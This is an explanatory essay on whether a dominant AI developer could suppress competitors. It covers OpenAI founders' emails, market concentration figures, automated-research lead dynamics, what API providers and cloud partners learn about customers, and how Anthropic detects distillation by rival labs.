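# Would a Dominant AI Company Abuse Its Power and Suppress Its Competitors?

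## What is the worry, and where does it come from?

The worry is that one company could come to supply AI to nearly every other business. Its customers' requests would pass through its computers, so it could see much of what they were building, and it could cut off any of them, including its competitors. A start-up that had built its product around the company's model would then have to accept the company's terms or start again with a worse model. Shippers made similar complaints about the railways in the nineteenth century. Unlike a railway, AI can do intellectual work, including part of the work of making better AI, so a company far enough ahead might use its own product to stay ahead.

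Economists define market power as the ability to raise prices or worsen terms profitably, even if some customers leave. A dominant developer is a leading AI company with lasting market power over AI that others need, and a monopoly is the extreme case. Several companies sell leading models in 2026, so the worry is mostly about where the industry is heading.

### What a frontier developer needs, and who depends on it

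A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it performs well on a very large set of examples. This takes data (text, code, images, records of people doing tasks), thousands of specialised chips in data centres, skilled staff, and the capital to pay for it all.

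The sums involved in developing AI have grown quickly. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published that the company should go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, for at most $12 million in purchases and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. It should also grow from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020. He thought that the hardware for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) might ultimately cost less than $10 billion. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single funding round.

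Sutskever had explained the reason for the growth a month earlier. Until about 2017, extra machines let a laboratory run more experiments side by side but could not make one big experiment finish sooner, so a university group could keep up with Google. Then engineers learned to make hundreds of processors work on the same experiment, and by Sutskever's estimate the smallest cluster that could compete became 10 to 100 times larger. In a January 2018 email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at Tesla, wrote that anyone could copy a published algorithm almost immediately, but only a company with the computers could exploit it at scale. He concluded that a small laboratory that published its work might be helping Google "for free".

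Most companies rent such models rather than train them. Through an application programming interface (API), the customer's software sends a request over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and return the answer. The customer never holds a copy of the model, and the developer can log the requests, limit them or stop answering. With an open-weight model, by contrast, anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, so the developer cannot easily withdraw it.

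Many businesses already depend on AI developers in this way. OpenAI (2025) reported that 4 million developers had built with its models and that its API processed 6 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the number of customers spending over $100,000 a year on its Claude models had grown sevenfold in a year, and that businesses that start with one use go on to expand. Some companies also need an AI developer to reach the public. OpenAI says that Canva, Figma, Zillow and Spotify, among others, have connected their apps to its chatbot, ChatGPT. An AI developer in that position could foreclose a rival by denying it either an input it needs or a route to its customers.

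A company can have many customers without locking them in. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* also reports that cheaper open models, several of them Chinese, are putting pressure on OpenAI's prices. A customer who can switch to one of these models has some protection against a supplier that turns hostile, if the model is good enough for the job.

### The emails of OpenAI's founders

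OpenAI's founders had this worry before OpenAI existed. Much of what they wrote to one another is now public, partly because OpenAI released it and partly through Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's mission. A jury rejected the suit because Musk had filed it too late (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI chose what to release in order to answer Musk, so its selection favours its own side. But the most important letter also appears almost word for word in a court filing transcribed in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

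On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, the London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, the year before. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The details, which followed in June, fit poorly with that aim because they gave a few people so much control. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and when it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz.

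Musk's fear centred on DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of what he called the laboratory's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Hassabis had a different concern. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces an email from a few weeks earlier in which he told Musk that giving AI away, as OpenAI was then promising to do, was no "panacea" for safety and might make the world more dangerous. Sutskever partly agreed. He told the other founders that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science" so long as everyone got the benefits, to which Musk answered "Yup".

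That exchange matters because openness was one of the founders' two remedies for concentrated power, and the other was balance. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, proposed to tell a magazine in March 2016 that many AI agents of about equal ability "could keep any one bad actor in check". By July 2017 the plans had moved some way from balance too. In the email that set out the staffing and hardware targets, Sutskever wrote "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage" and suggested exclusive access to the designs of Cerebras, a chip start-up, which would put OpenAI "far ahead of the competition". The founders thought they had to catch Google, which by Sutskever's estimate had around 100,000 processors in one research group alone, and they did not see this as a bid for domination. But a rival who read that email would have had the same grounds for alarm that the founders had about DeepMind.

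Two of OpenAI's founders came to have the same fear about a third. In the summer of 2017 the founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise money, and they negotiated over who would control it. Musk wrote on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. He planned a board of sixteen, on which he would end up with about a quarter of the influence. Sutskever and Brockman did not trust that this would happen. On 20 September they wrote to Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said that he did not want such control, but the negotiation had persuaded them that it was extremely important to him. "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship," they wrote. "So do we." They argued that it was therefore unwise to set up "a structure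 where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

In the same letter, they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals, and they admitted that the prospect of money had kept them quiet about control. They also rejected one of Musk's reassurances, that their freedom to leave was their greatest power. They argued that once a company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual in it, so resigning would not restrain anyone. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and that they could either leave and start something on their own or stay with OpenAI as a nonprofit.

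The emails show that well-informed people took the danger seriously and saw one another as a source of it, but not that DeepMind or Musk planned a dictatorship. Everyone who warned of the danger also wanted money or staff for a competing project. The founders' forecasts of dominance were also poor. In January 2018 Musk warned that everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance", and that December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google, without a dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%." OpenAI did change, raising billions of dollars, and Google did not end up as the only relevant company.

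The heads of the leading companies still voice the worry. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that either "a small handful of companies" will hold power in the future or people will hold it in a decentralised way. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named AI companies themselves as a tier of risk because they control large data centres, know best how to use the models, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

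### The argument in four premises

Stated as an argument, the worry has four premises:

1. One developer could become dominant.
2. It would have the means to watch its rivals and to stop them.
3. It would use those means.
4. Nothing outside the company would stop it in time.

The first depends largely on the lead, which is how far one developer is ahead of the next, in months or in capability. Leads have tended to close. A future lead might not, because AI research automation, the use of AI systems to improve AI systems, could most help the company that already has the best ones. Internal deployment could add to this advantage, because a developer may use a model for its own research before selling it, or without ever selling it. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes this route to a lasting advantage and the ways it could fail. Self-improvement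 might stall and let competitors catch up, or a change in how companies build AI might make the frontier cheaper to reach.

Any of the four premises could be false while the other three were true. A dominant company might be unable to read its customers' data. It might be able to read the data and cut rivals off, but lose more business than it gained by doing so. Or it might try, and a court might order it to stop within a month. The conclusion requires all four premises, so someone who gave each a 70% chance and treated them as unrelated would put the conclusion at about 24%. That figure is a rough guide, because the premises are somewhat related in practice: a very long lead would make dominance more likely and outside intervention harder. But however related they are, the conclusion can't be more likely than the least likely premise, and it is usually less likely. Confidence that a company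 would become dominant therefore can't make up for doubt about whether it would misbehave.

Sutskever and Brockman in effect declined to argue about the third premise. They claimed that nobody should have the option of becoming a dictator, whatever their present intentions, not that Musk would become one. According to notes that Musk's associate Shivon Zilis took in August 2017, they wanted an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would ever have absolute control of AGI. Such an agreement would have been a binding commitment, meaning a promise that someone other than its maker can enforce or that its maker would lose a lot by breaking. People who agree on the facts can still differ about how worried to be, because some judge a company by what it would probably do and others by the worst it could do. Probable conduct seems the better guide when courts could later undo the harm, but the case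 for looking at the worst gets stronger as the harm gets harder to reverse.

### Three harms that are easy to confuse

A monopoly usually means **higher prices and less choice** for customers, even if the company never attacked a rival. If its competitors fail through their own mistakes, it can still charge more.

**Suppression** means weakening a rival by means other than offering a better or cheaper product. It hurts the rival at once, but customers may notice nothing for years, and may even enjoy low prices in the meantime. Suppression can be hard to recognise. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to all of OpenAI's staff "to try to kill it". OpenAI promptly raised salaries by $100,000 each. Altman's account of DeepMind's motive was hearsay, and healthy competitors also bid for talented people.

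A separate worry is that **political power** could become so concentrated in a few people or organisations that others can no longer check them. 80,000 Hours describes one economic path to this that does not involve an outright political takeover. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who work and pay taxes. If machines did most of the work and AI companies supplied most of the revenue, that reason would weaken and the companies would gain influence over governments. This is a long way off, since no company today earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP. The harm also does not require a monopoly. Three firms could compete fiercely on price and together still hold more political influence than is safe for a democracy, and breaking up the largest would not necessarily help.

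Market power makes all three harms easier to inflict, but a company can have it without abusing it. A company may become dominant because its model is the best and customers prefer it, in which case its rivals have lost fairly. Competition law in both the United States and the European Union allows a firm to be dominant but forbids certain ways of gaining or using that position. A refusal to supply is not always suppression either. A developer may cut off a customer who has not paid, who is using the model to plan a crime, or who is distilling the model, which means training another, usually weaker, model on its outputs. A developer that held nine-tenths of the market and still served its competitors on the same terms as everyone else would satisfy the first two premises but be a counterexample to the third.

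## Could one AI developer become dominant?

OpenAI came close to dominance in 2023. At the end of that year its GPT-4 models, used in both OpenAI and Microsoft products, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI. By November 2024 sixteen laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives both figures and describes competition so fierce that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's for the first time, according to *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (PYMNTS, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

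Korinek, an economist, and Vipra, who studies technology policy, still think the market tends strongly to concentrate. They compare it with the internet platforms of the early 2000s. Many of those companies competed at a loss for years, each hoping to outlast the others, until a shake-out left one or a few with large profits. If AI developers are making the same bet, today's price war is weak evidence about how many of them will survive.

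### Costs that favour the largest seller

A developer pays the same to train a model whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and they report that spending on computing for leading systems had grown about threefold a year for fifteen years. Serving one more customer costs far less than training, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest average cost per customer.

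Rising training costs also limit how many developers the market can support. Suppose all developers together earn $60 billion a year before they pay for training, and a competitive model costs $10 billion a year to train. Six developers can then break even. If training costs triple each year while earnings only double, the market can support four the next year and two the year after. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs increasingly push the market towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve a market more cheaply than several. They add that the market is growing too, and that nobody knows whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

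So far demand has roughly kept up. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5 times in the first eight months of 2026. But Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company's filing for a stock-market listing, as reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). The evidence for high fixed costs is strong, but it doesn't yet show that the market has room for only one or two developers.

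The low cost of extra users is a weaker advantage in AI than in ordinary software, because every answer uses chip time. *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, Asplund's note for investors, reports that when demand for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model exceeded the company's computing capacity in 2026, the service got worse, Anthropic tightened usage limits, and software developers went back to OpenAI. A company that cannot get enough chips cannot take the whole market, even if every customer prefers its model.

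Developers also benefit from economies of scope, meaning that it costs less to make several products together than to make each separately. The same model can correct prose, plan a holiday and find errors in code, so a company that wanted to sell only one of these services would have to pay for much of the same general ability. Korinek and Vipra expect this saving to be very large, but they infer it from how models work and do not measure it. A specialist can also avoid training a model from scratch by fine-tuning an open-weight model, which means training it a little further on examples from one field. This costs much less, and many firms already own suitable examples.

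### Does proprietary data give a lasting advantage?

Internet platforms grew partly through a feedback loop in which users produced data that improved the product, which attracted more users. Korinek and Vipra think that AI developers benefit from such a loop too, but that user data is not the main reason AI models improve. AI also lacks much of the network effect that protects a social network, since a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins.

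Korinek and Vipra also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed in 2024 that a data loop can favour the firm that is behind if each additional batch of data helps less than the one before. Suppose a model's error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, and the leader has 100 million examples while the follower has one million. Another million examples would cut the follower's errors by 29% and the leader's by 0.5%. But a leader with a hundred times as many users may also collect a hundred times as many new examples. Both companies' error rates would then fall by the same proportion, and the follower's would remain ten times as high as the leader's. Diminishing returns therefore help a follower most when it can get data without first winning users, or when both error rates become so low that customers stop noticing the difference.

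A follower can buy data, have a model write practice material, or let a model learn by trial and error in a simulated environment. The last two methods use computing power to produce data. Korinek and Vipra quote an estimate, made before OpenAI released GPT-5, that about 70% of that model's training data would be synthetic. But good public text is running short, and owners have begun to block access to theirs. A 2024 survey found that 79% of news sites in the United States blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Google can train on YouTube, Meta on Facebook and Instagram, and Elon Musk's xAI on posts from X.

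The companies' record suggests that owning such data isn't decisive. At the end of 2023, Google had data from search, email and video but only a 7% share of spending, while OpenAI led the market without a comparable store of data. Anthropic, which owns no search engine or social network, now outsells OpenAI. xAI had access to X's data and built one of the three best-rated models within 17 months of its founding, but Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign of how much a newcomer can achieve with enough money.

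Private data probably matters more in narrow fields, such as hospital treatment or factory operations. Those records mostly belong to the hospital or the manufacturer, which can take them to another developer. It is harder to judge the advantage a developer gains from records of AI agents carrying out long office or programming tasks. The public internet contains few such records, and a developer's customers produce more every time they use the product. Few people outside the companies that hold these records know how much they improve a model, so outsiders should be least confident about this part of the data argument.

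### Chips, staff and cloud companies

Nvidia supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. According to Korinek and Vipra, it supplied all the leading developers. Nvidia's position gives it power over developers, but does not by itself favour one developer over another. To gain an advantage from the chip supply, a developer would have to secure chips that its rivals then could not get.

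Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists Anthropic's agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity, with Google and Broadcom for another five, and with SpaceX for access to its data centres. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Contracts of that size could leave less computing capacity for other developers. They also make Anthropic dependent on competitors, because Google sells its own Gemini models and SpaceX owns xAI.

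Skilled staff are scarce in a similar way. It takes years to learn how to train a leading model, and the people who can do it like to work where the computers and the best colleagues are, so a new laboratory has to pay a premium to hire them. Small laboratories have also lost whole teams. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, while paying the start-up $650 million for a licence, and Korinek and Vipra report similar deals between Amazon and Adept and between Google and Character.ai. But people who leave a leader take what they know with them. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which is now OpenAI's strongest rival and has overtaken it in sales. The scarcity of talent is therefore poor evidence that a leader would stay ahead.

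Ties between AI developers and cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could shift control of the market even if no developer becomes dominant. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, which was developing competing models, could use its position as OpenAI's main investor and exclusive cloud supplier to "strangle OpenAI". That exclusivity has since ended, and Asplund reports that Amazon's and Google's clouds now offer OpenAI's models too. Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, hold large stakes in Anthropic and also sell it computing power. Ehsan points out that some of their investment returns to them as payment for cloud services, which makes it hard to tell how much demand there would be without it.

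Such ties can benefit customers, because a combined firm needs one profit margin where two separate firms would each add their own. They can also make a market look more open than it is. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, observes that several competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. Of the leading developers, Google gains the most from integration. It designs its own AI chips, rents out computing power, owns large stores of data and can offer its model to users of Gmail and Google Docs. If integration were the strongest reason to expect one developer to become dominant, Google would be the most likely company to do so. After Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting".

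### What holds a leader back

Prices for a given quality of AI fall quickly. Korinek and Vipra calculate that the cost of producing a given amount of text with OpenAI's best model fell by 92% in the twenty months after GPT-4 appeared, while the quality rose. So a customer satisfied with last year's performance soon has many cheap suppliers to choose from. Falling prices offer less protection to a customer who needs the best model available, such as a company defending itself against hackers who already have it. Meanwhile, the cost of training a new leading model has gone up.

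Open-weight models limit what a leader can charge, but only while some company is willing to pay for training and then give away the result. Meta released its Llama models partly because it made its money from advertising and so lost nothing by giving them away, and partly because its first version was too weak to sell. A company that catches up may stop giving its models away. Korinek and Vipra also think that open release could become impossible if models grow dangerous enough.

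Distillation lets a follower recover part of a leader's advantage, unless the leader detects and blocks it. A follower cannot easily overtake the leader this way, because it is learning from a model the leader has already built. If the leader keeps its best model for internal use, rivals have no outputs from it to copy.

Customers can also use several suppliers. The developers who left Anthropic when its service deteriorated were evidently not locked in. Large organisations may find switching harder because, as Marciniak notes, they have fitted their data, security checks and staff training to one supplier. Futurum reads Anthropic's corporate business as a sign of pricing power. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from enterprises, and the number of customers spending over $1 million a year doubled to more than 1,000 between February and early April 2026. Rapid growth shows that customers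 like a product, but it doesn't show that they would stay if its price doubled. Eight of the ten largest American companies pay Anthropic, but they may also pay OpenAI and Google.

### How concentrated is the market now?

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. If four firms each hold 25% of a market, the index is 4 × 25², or 2,500. A complete monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. US authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, having lowered the threshold from 2,500 in 2023.

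Akimitsu has calculated the index for each layer of the AI supply chain. For developers of frontier models, it was only about 490 in 2025, roughly what it would be if twenty companies of equal size shared the market.

| Layer | What the index measures | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Frontier models released, 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Developers | Use through OpenRouter, July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 |
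| Cloud computing | Infrastructure services, 2025 | 1,410 | 7 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Supply, 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | Supply, 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | Supply | about 10,000 | 1 |

The figure of 490 is very weak evidence about market power. It is calculated from each developer's share of a sample of 164 frontier models released in 2025. A model that nobody buys counts as much as one that earns $50 billion, and a developer that releases ten versions of a model seems ten times as big as one that releases a single version. If one company made 5% of the releases and took 90% of the revenue, the release index could still be 490, but the revenue index would be at least 8,100.

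Usage is a better measure, though the available data cover only a small part of the market. They come from OpenRouter, a service that lets a customer's software send requests to many companies' models. In July 2026 its largest provider had 19% of the activity, no other reached 16%, and Chinese open-weight models drew about 66%. People who use such a service are the most likely to compare providers, so the market is probably more concentrated than OpenRouter's traffic. Akimitsu's concentration index is also a lower bound, because it includes the unnamed small providers in total activity but leaves out their squared shares.

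Nobody publishes reliable revenue shares for the whole market, but they can be roughly estimated. According to You and Bye, Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) was $65 billion at the end of July 2026, and OpenAI's was over $40 billion in August. They quote an estimate that generative AI as a whole was approaching $200 billion a year. Anthropic would then have about 33% of the market and OpenAI about 20%, and together they would contribute roughly 1,460 points to the index before counting other companies. If these two companies were the whole market, the index would be about 5,300.

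The right answer for the most capable models probably lies between those numbers. It depends on which products a customer would accept as substitutes. A translation agency might consider thirty models, but a bank that wants an AI agent to rewrite old software might consider three.

The comparison also overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. When a customer buys a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only the part it receives. Even so, Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI remarkably fast. Its revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $11.5 billion in the second, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). By the end of October its annual run rate was about $81 billion. Anthropic calculates this by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by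 13 and adding twelve times its monthly subscription revenue, so one busy month can inflate it. Multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four gives about $68 billion. Anthropic warns that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

A developer that wins a large share of customers within a year could lose it just as quickly. In the chip layers, however, customers have almost no alternative suppliers, and a newcomer would need many years to build the factories. Nvidia's 86% share of accelerators would alone add about 7,400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. A company seeking a worldwide monopoly in models would also have to displace China's developers, which made 79 of the 164 model releases in 2025, compared with 68 by American developers.

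### What a dominant developer could charge

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) examines what would happen if a dominant supplier did emerge. It models a country that imports AI from a single foreign company, which can charge a fee for each unit of AI used and an access fee that every business pays before it can use any.

The usage fee raises the cost of everything businesses make with AI, while the access fee reduces the number of businesses. Suppose consumers spend $1 billion a year on a type of product and its makers keep 20% of this after their running costs, leaving $200 million to cover fixed costs. If each maker has fixed costs of $2 million, the market can support 100 of them. An access fee of another $2 million each cuts that to 50, even if consumers spend as much as before. Consumers then have fewer products to choose from, and start-ups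 find it harder to enter the market.

Each customer's ability to do without AI limits what the supplier can charge. In the model, a business will pay up to the point where it would do just as well by going back to human workers, and the supplier usually sets its fees at that point. If a government caps one fee, the supplier raises the other. Athey and Scott Morton also describe a "double harm" to workers whom AI has replaced. Their wages fall when AI arrives. If the supplier later raises its price a little, goods become more expensive, but the old jobs do not come back because businesses keep using AI.

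These results depend on assuming a monopoly, so they cannot show that one is likely. The model also assumes that the supplier's profits go abroad, which fits a country that imports AI much better than it fits the United States. But it helps explain why substitutes matter so much. If a business can switch to an open-weight model that is almost as good, that alternative limits what the dominant supplier can charge, rather than the cost of rehiring people. Athey and Scott Morton cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that it may be hard to stop fast followers. But they also point out that a country that has lost the skills and organisations to do a job without AI has a worse alternative, so its supplier can charge more.

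### What if AI does the research?

All of these forces operated while people did most of the work of improving AI. Automating that work could shift competition in favor of the company that already has the best models. Korinek and Vipra call this an "intelligence feedback loop" because each model speeds up work on the next. They think the leader may extend its lead if progress does not become harder too quickly.

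Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower, and its pace of progress triples on the day its AI can take over its research. The follower continues at the old pace, reaches the same point six months later, and then triples its pace too. The table shows each company's capability, measured in months of progress at the old pace beyond the point where AI can take over research.

| Months after the leader automates | Leader | Follower | Gap in capability |
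|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | −3 | 12 |
| 6 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 12 | 36 | 18 | 18 |

The follower still reaches each level of capability six months after the leader. But progress is now three times as fast, so the gap in capability has grown from 6 to 18 months of progress at the old pace.

A lead of eighteen months is big enough to win many customers, though many of them could still manage with the weaker model. Korinek and Vipra give ratings for chatbots based on which of two answers users prefer. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 1,186, and OpenAI's best model of September 2024 scored 1,340. The rating formula implies that users would prefer the newer model's answer about 71% of the time. In November 2024, by comparison, the top two companies' models were so close that users preferred the better one only 55% of the time. The ratings may understate the difference on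 difficult work, because a model that finishes a job is worth much more than one that nearly finishes it.

The example assumes that the two companies follow the same path, that neither helps nor hinders the other, and that the tripling is permanent. Changing any of these assumptions changes the outcome a lot:

- If the leader sells its automated researcher from the first day, the follower's progress triples too. The gap stays at 6, and the follower now needs only two months to make up that distance.
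- If the follower has fewer chips, and automation only doubles its pace, it reaches the 18-month mark nine months after the leader did. The lead then grows on the calendar as well, and it continues to grow.
- If ideas get harder to find, and the leader drops back to the old pace after six months, the follower keeps its faster pace until it has covered the same ground. By month 12 the gap is back to 6.

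Internal deployment and access to chips therefore matter more to the outcome than the size of the speed-up. A leader that wanted to stay ahead would have a reason to keep its best research model to itself, which would also protect the model from distillation. But it would then have less revenue to buy chips, because it wouldn't be selling that model.

Developers are trying to build AI that improves AI. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who went through Anthropic's listing documents, concludes that "closing the loop" in this way is the company's core business plan, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. The documents describe Anthropic's strategy to investors but don't show how close the company is to achieving it.

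AI's contribution to the work is easiest to see in programming. Google announced in 2024 that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code, which Korinek and Vipra cite as a sign that the loop was already operating. The jump in sales in 2026 is more recent but indirect evidence. One explanation You and Bye offer is that the developers' coding agents became good enough around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. AI companies can use the same agents on their own software.

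Neither fact measures how much faster AI research has become. AI can write a larger share of the code without speeding up discovery, because someone still has to choose the experiments and interpret the results. Sales of coding agents show that customers find them useful, but those customers write many kinds of software.

To triple the speed of a research project, AI would have to cut its total time by two-thirds, including the time spent waiting for experiments to run. An agent that writes code in minutes does not achieve that if people still have to check its work and experiments have to queue for chips. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all automate their research within a few months of each other, the gaps between them may widen without any of them becoming dominant. To become dominant, one company would probably have to automate its research well before the others, keep the resulting models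 to itself, and have enough chips to use them.

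## What can an AI supplier learn about its rivals?

An AI developer can learn a lot about a company that uses its model, because the company has to send the model whatever it wants the model to work on. If a start-up sells a coding assistant that runs on a frontier developer's API, and the developer sells a coding assistant too, the start-up is sending that information to a competitor.

### What reaches the developer's servers

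When the start-up opens an account, it gives a name, an email address and payment details. It receives a key, a secret code that its software attaches to every request so that the developer knows whom to bill. The key alone lets the developer count the start-up's requests hour by hour. If they triple in a month, the start-up is probably growing. Each request also carries metadata, technical details such as the time, the sender's internet address and the model version.

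The contents of a request reveal more. A request usually begins with a system prompt, the standing instructions that make the model behave like the start-up's product. The user's question follows, along with the files needed to answer it, which for a coding assistant means the source code of the start-up's customers. If the model works as an agent, the request also describes the tools it may use, such as a search engine or a database. When the model calls a tool, the start-up's software runs it and sends back the result. Over a long task, the developer's servers therefore also receive the order of the steps and the errors along the way.

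The developer doesn't see work that the start-up does on its own machines or requests that it sends to other developers. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware sends no data to the model's maker.

### Contracts, deletion and who can check

A developer that receives data may have promised not to use it. In 2025 the standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic ruled out training on API customers' data unless the customer opted in. A ban on training doesn't stop a product manager from reading a competitor's prompts for ideas, so the customer also needs a limit on who may look at its data and for what purpose.

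Deletion is a second protection. OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to keep API requests and answers for up to 30 days, mainly to detect abuse. Approved customers could get zero data retention, which meant OpenAI discarded the contents once the model had answered. After a developer deletes a rival's requests, its employees can't go back and read them. But software can still examine a request as it passes through, and the developer can still tell from its billing records how fast the customer is growing.

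A court can also override a deletion schedule. In May 2025 the judge handling the *New York Times*' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with zero retention, because it kept no logs for them.

Customers can't inspect the developer's servers to see whether it keeps these promises. Encryption protects a request on its way there, but in an ordinary API service the developer's computers have to decrypt the text before the model can process it. Outside auditors can test whether product staff have permission to open customer logs. They would have more trouble finding out whether somebody with permission had described the contents to a colleague, and a customer can't sue over a breach of contract it doesn't know about.

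### What cloud companies learned about their AI partners

The best official evidence on sensitive information passing between AI companies comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can order companies to hand over internal documents. The study covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In each partnership, the AI developer is a customer of a cloud company that also makes its own models.

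At least one cloud company could see how many customers its AI developer partner had and tracked the partner's weekly revenue. In at least one case, the contract required the developer to share such data. Some cloud companies also gained access to their partners' models and development methods. In at least one partnership, engineers from one company worked inside the other, and one of the companies called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. One document shows that a cloud company planned to use distillation under a partnership agreement, training its own models on its partner's outputs. One cloud company described its partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive.

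Cloud companies learn about other developers too. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each run a service where customers choose among many companies' models, including the cloud company's own, and Microsoft listed nearly 1,700 models in 2024. According to the FTC's staff, at least one of the three tracked how often customers used its own models rather than other companies', and used this to make business decisions. A supermarket with its own brand has the same advantage, since it knows what sells before it decides what to make. A start-up that buys a model through a cloud company for more privacy may therefore be exchanging one possible competitor for another.

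Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in its press release that such partnerships can "reveal sensitive information that can undermine fair competition". Two commissioners thought the study was too narrow to support such conclusions. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the study but dismissed its section on implications as speculation that readers should skip or read "with tremendous skepticism".

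Ferguson's criticism of the predictions seems fair, but it doesn't apply to the documents, which show that sensitive information reached at least some of the cloud companies. They don't show that anyone used it to damage a partner, and the staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. The companies supplied their information by September 2024, and the relationships have changed since. The study also offers little evidence about ordinary API customers. A developer that agrees by contract to share its revenue figures with an investor is in a very different position from a start-up with an API key, and the staff did not find that product teams were reading customers' prompts.

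### How developers catch distillers

The clearest case of a developer analysing usage to identify competitors is the detection of distillation, in which a laboratory trains its model on another model's answers. This requires a great many answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories that want Claude's answers have to use resellers or accounts under false names. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes in general terms how the company detects this activity.

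A single request rarely identifies a distiller, because many honest customers also ask for a data analysis with the reasoning spelled out. But few customers send tens of thousands of variations on that prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic's software looks for such repetition, and for prompts that try to make Claude write out its reasoning, which is especially useful for training. To work out who controls the accounts, Anthropic compares internet addresses and metadata, and sometimes asks other companies whether they have seen the same activity.

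In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its models, through about 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

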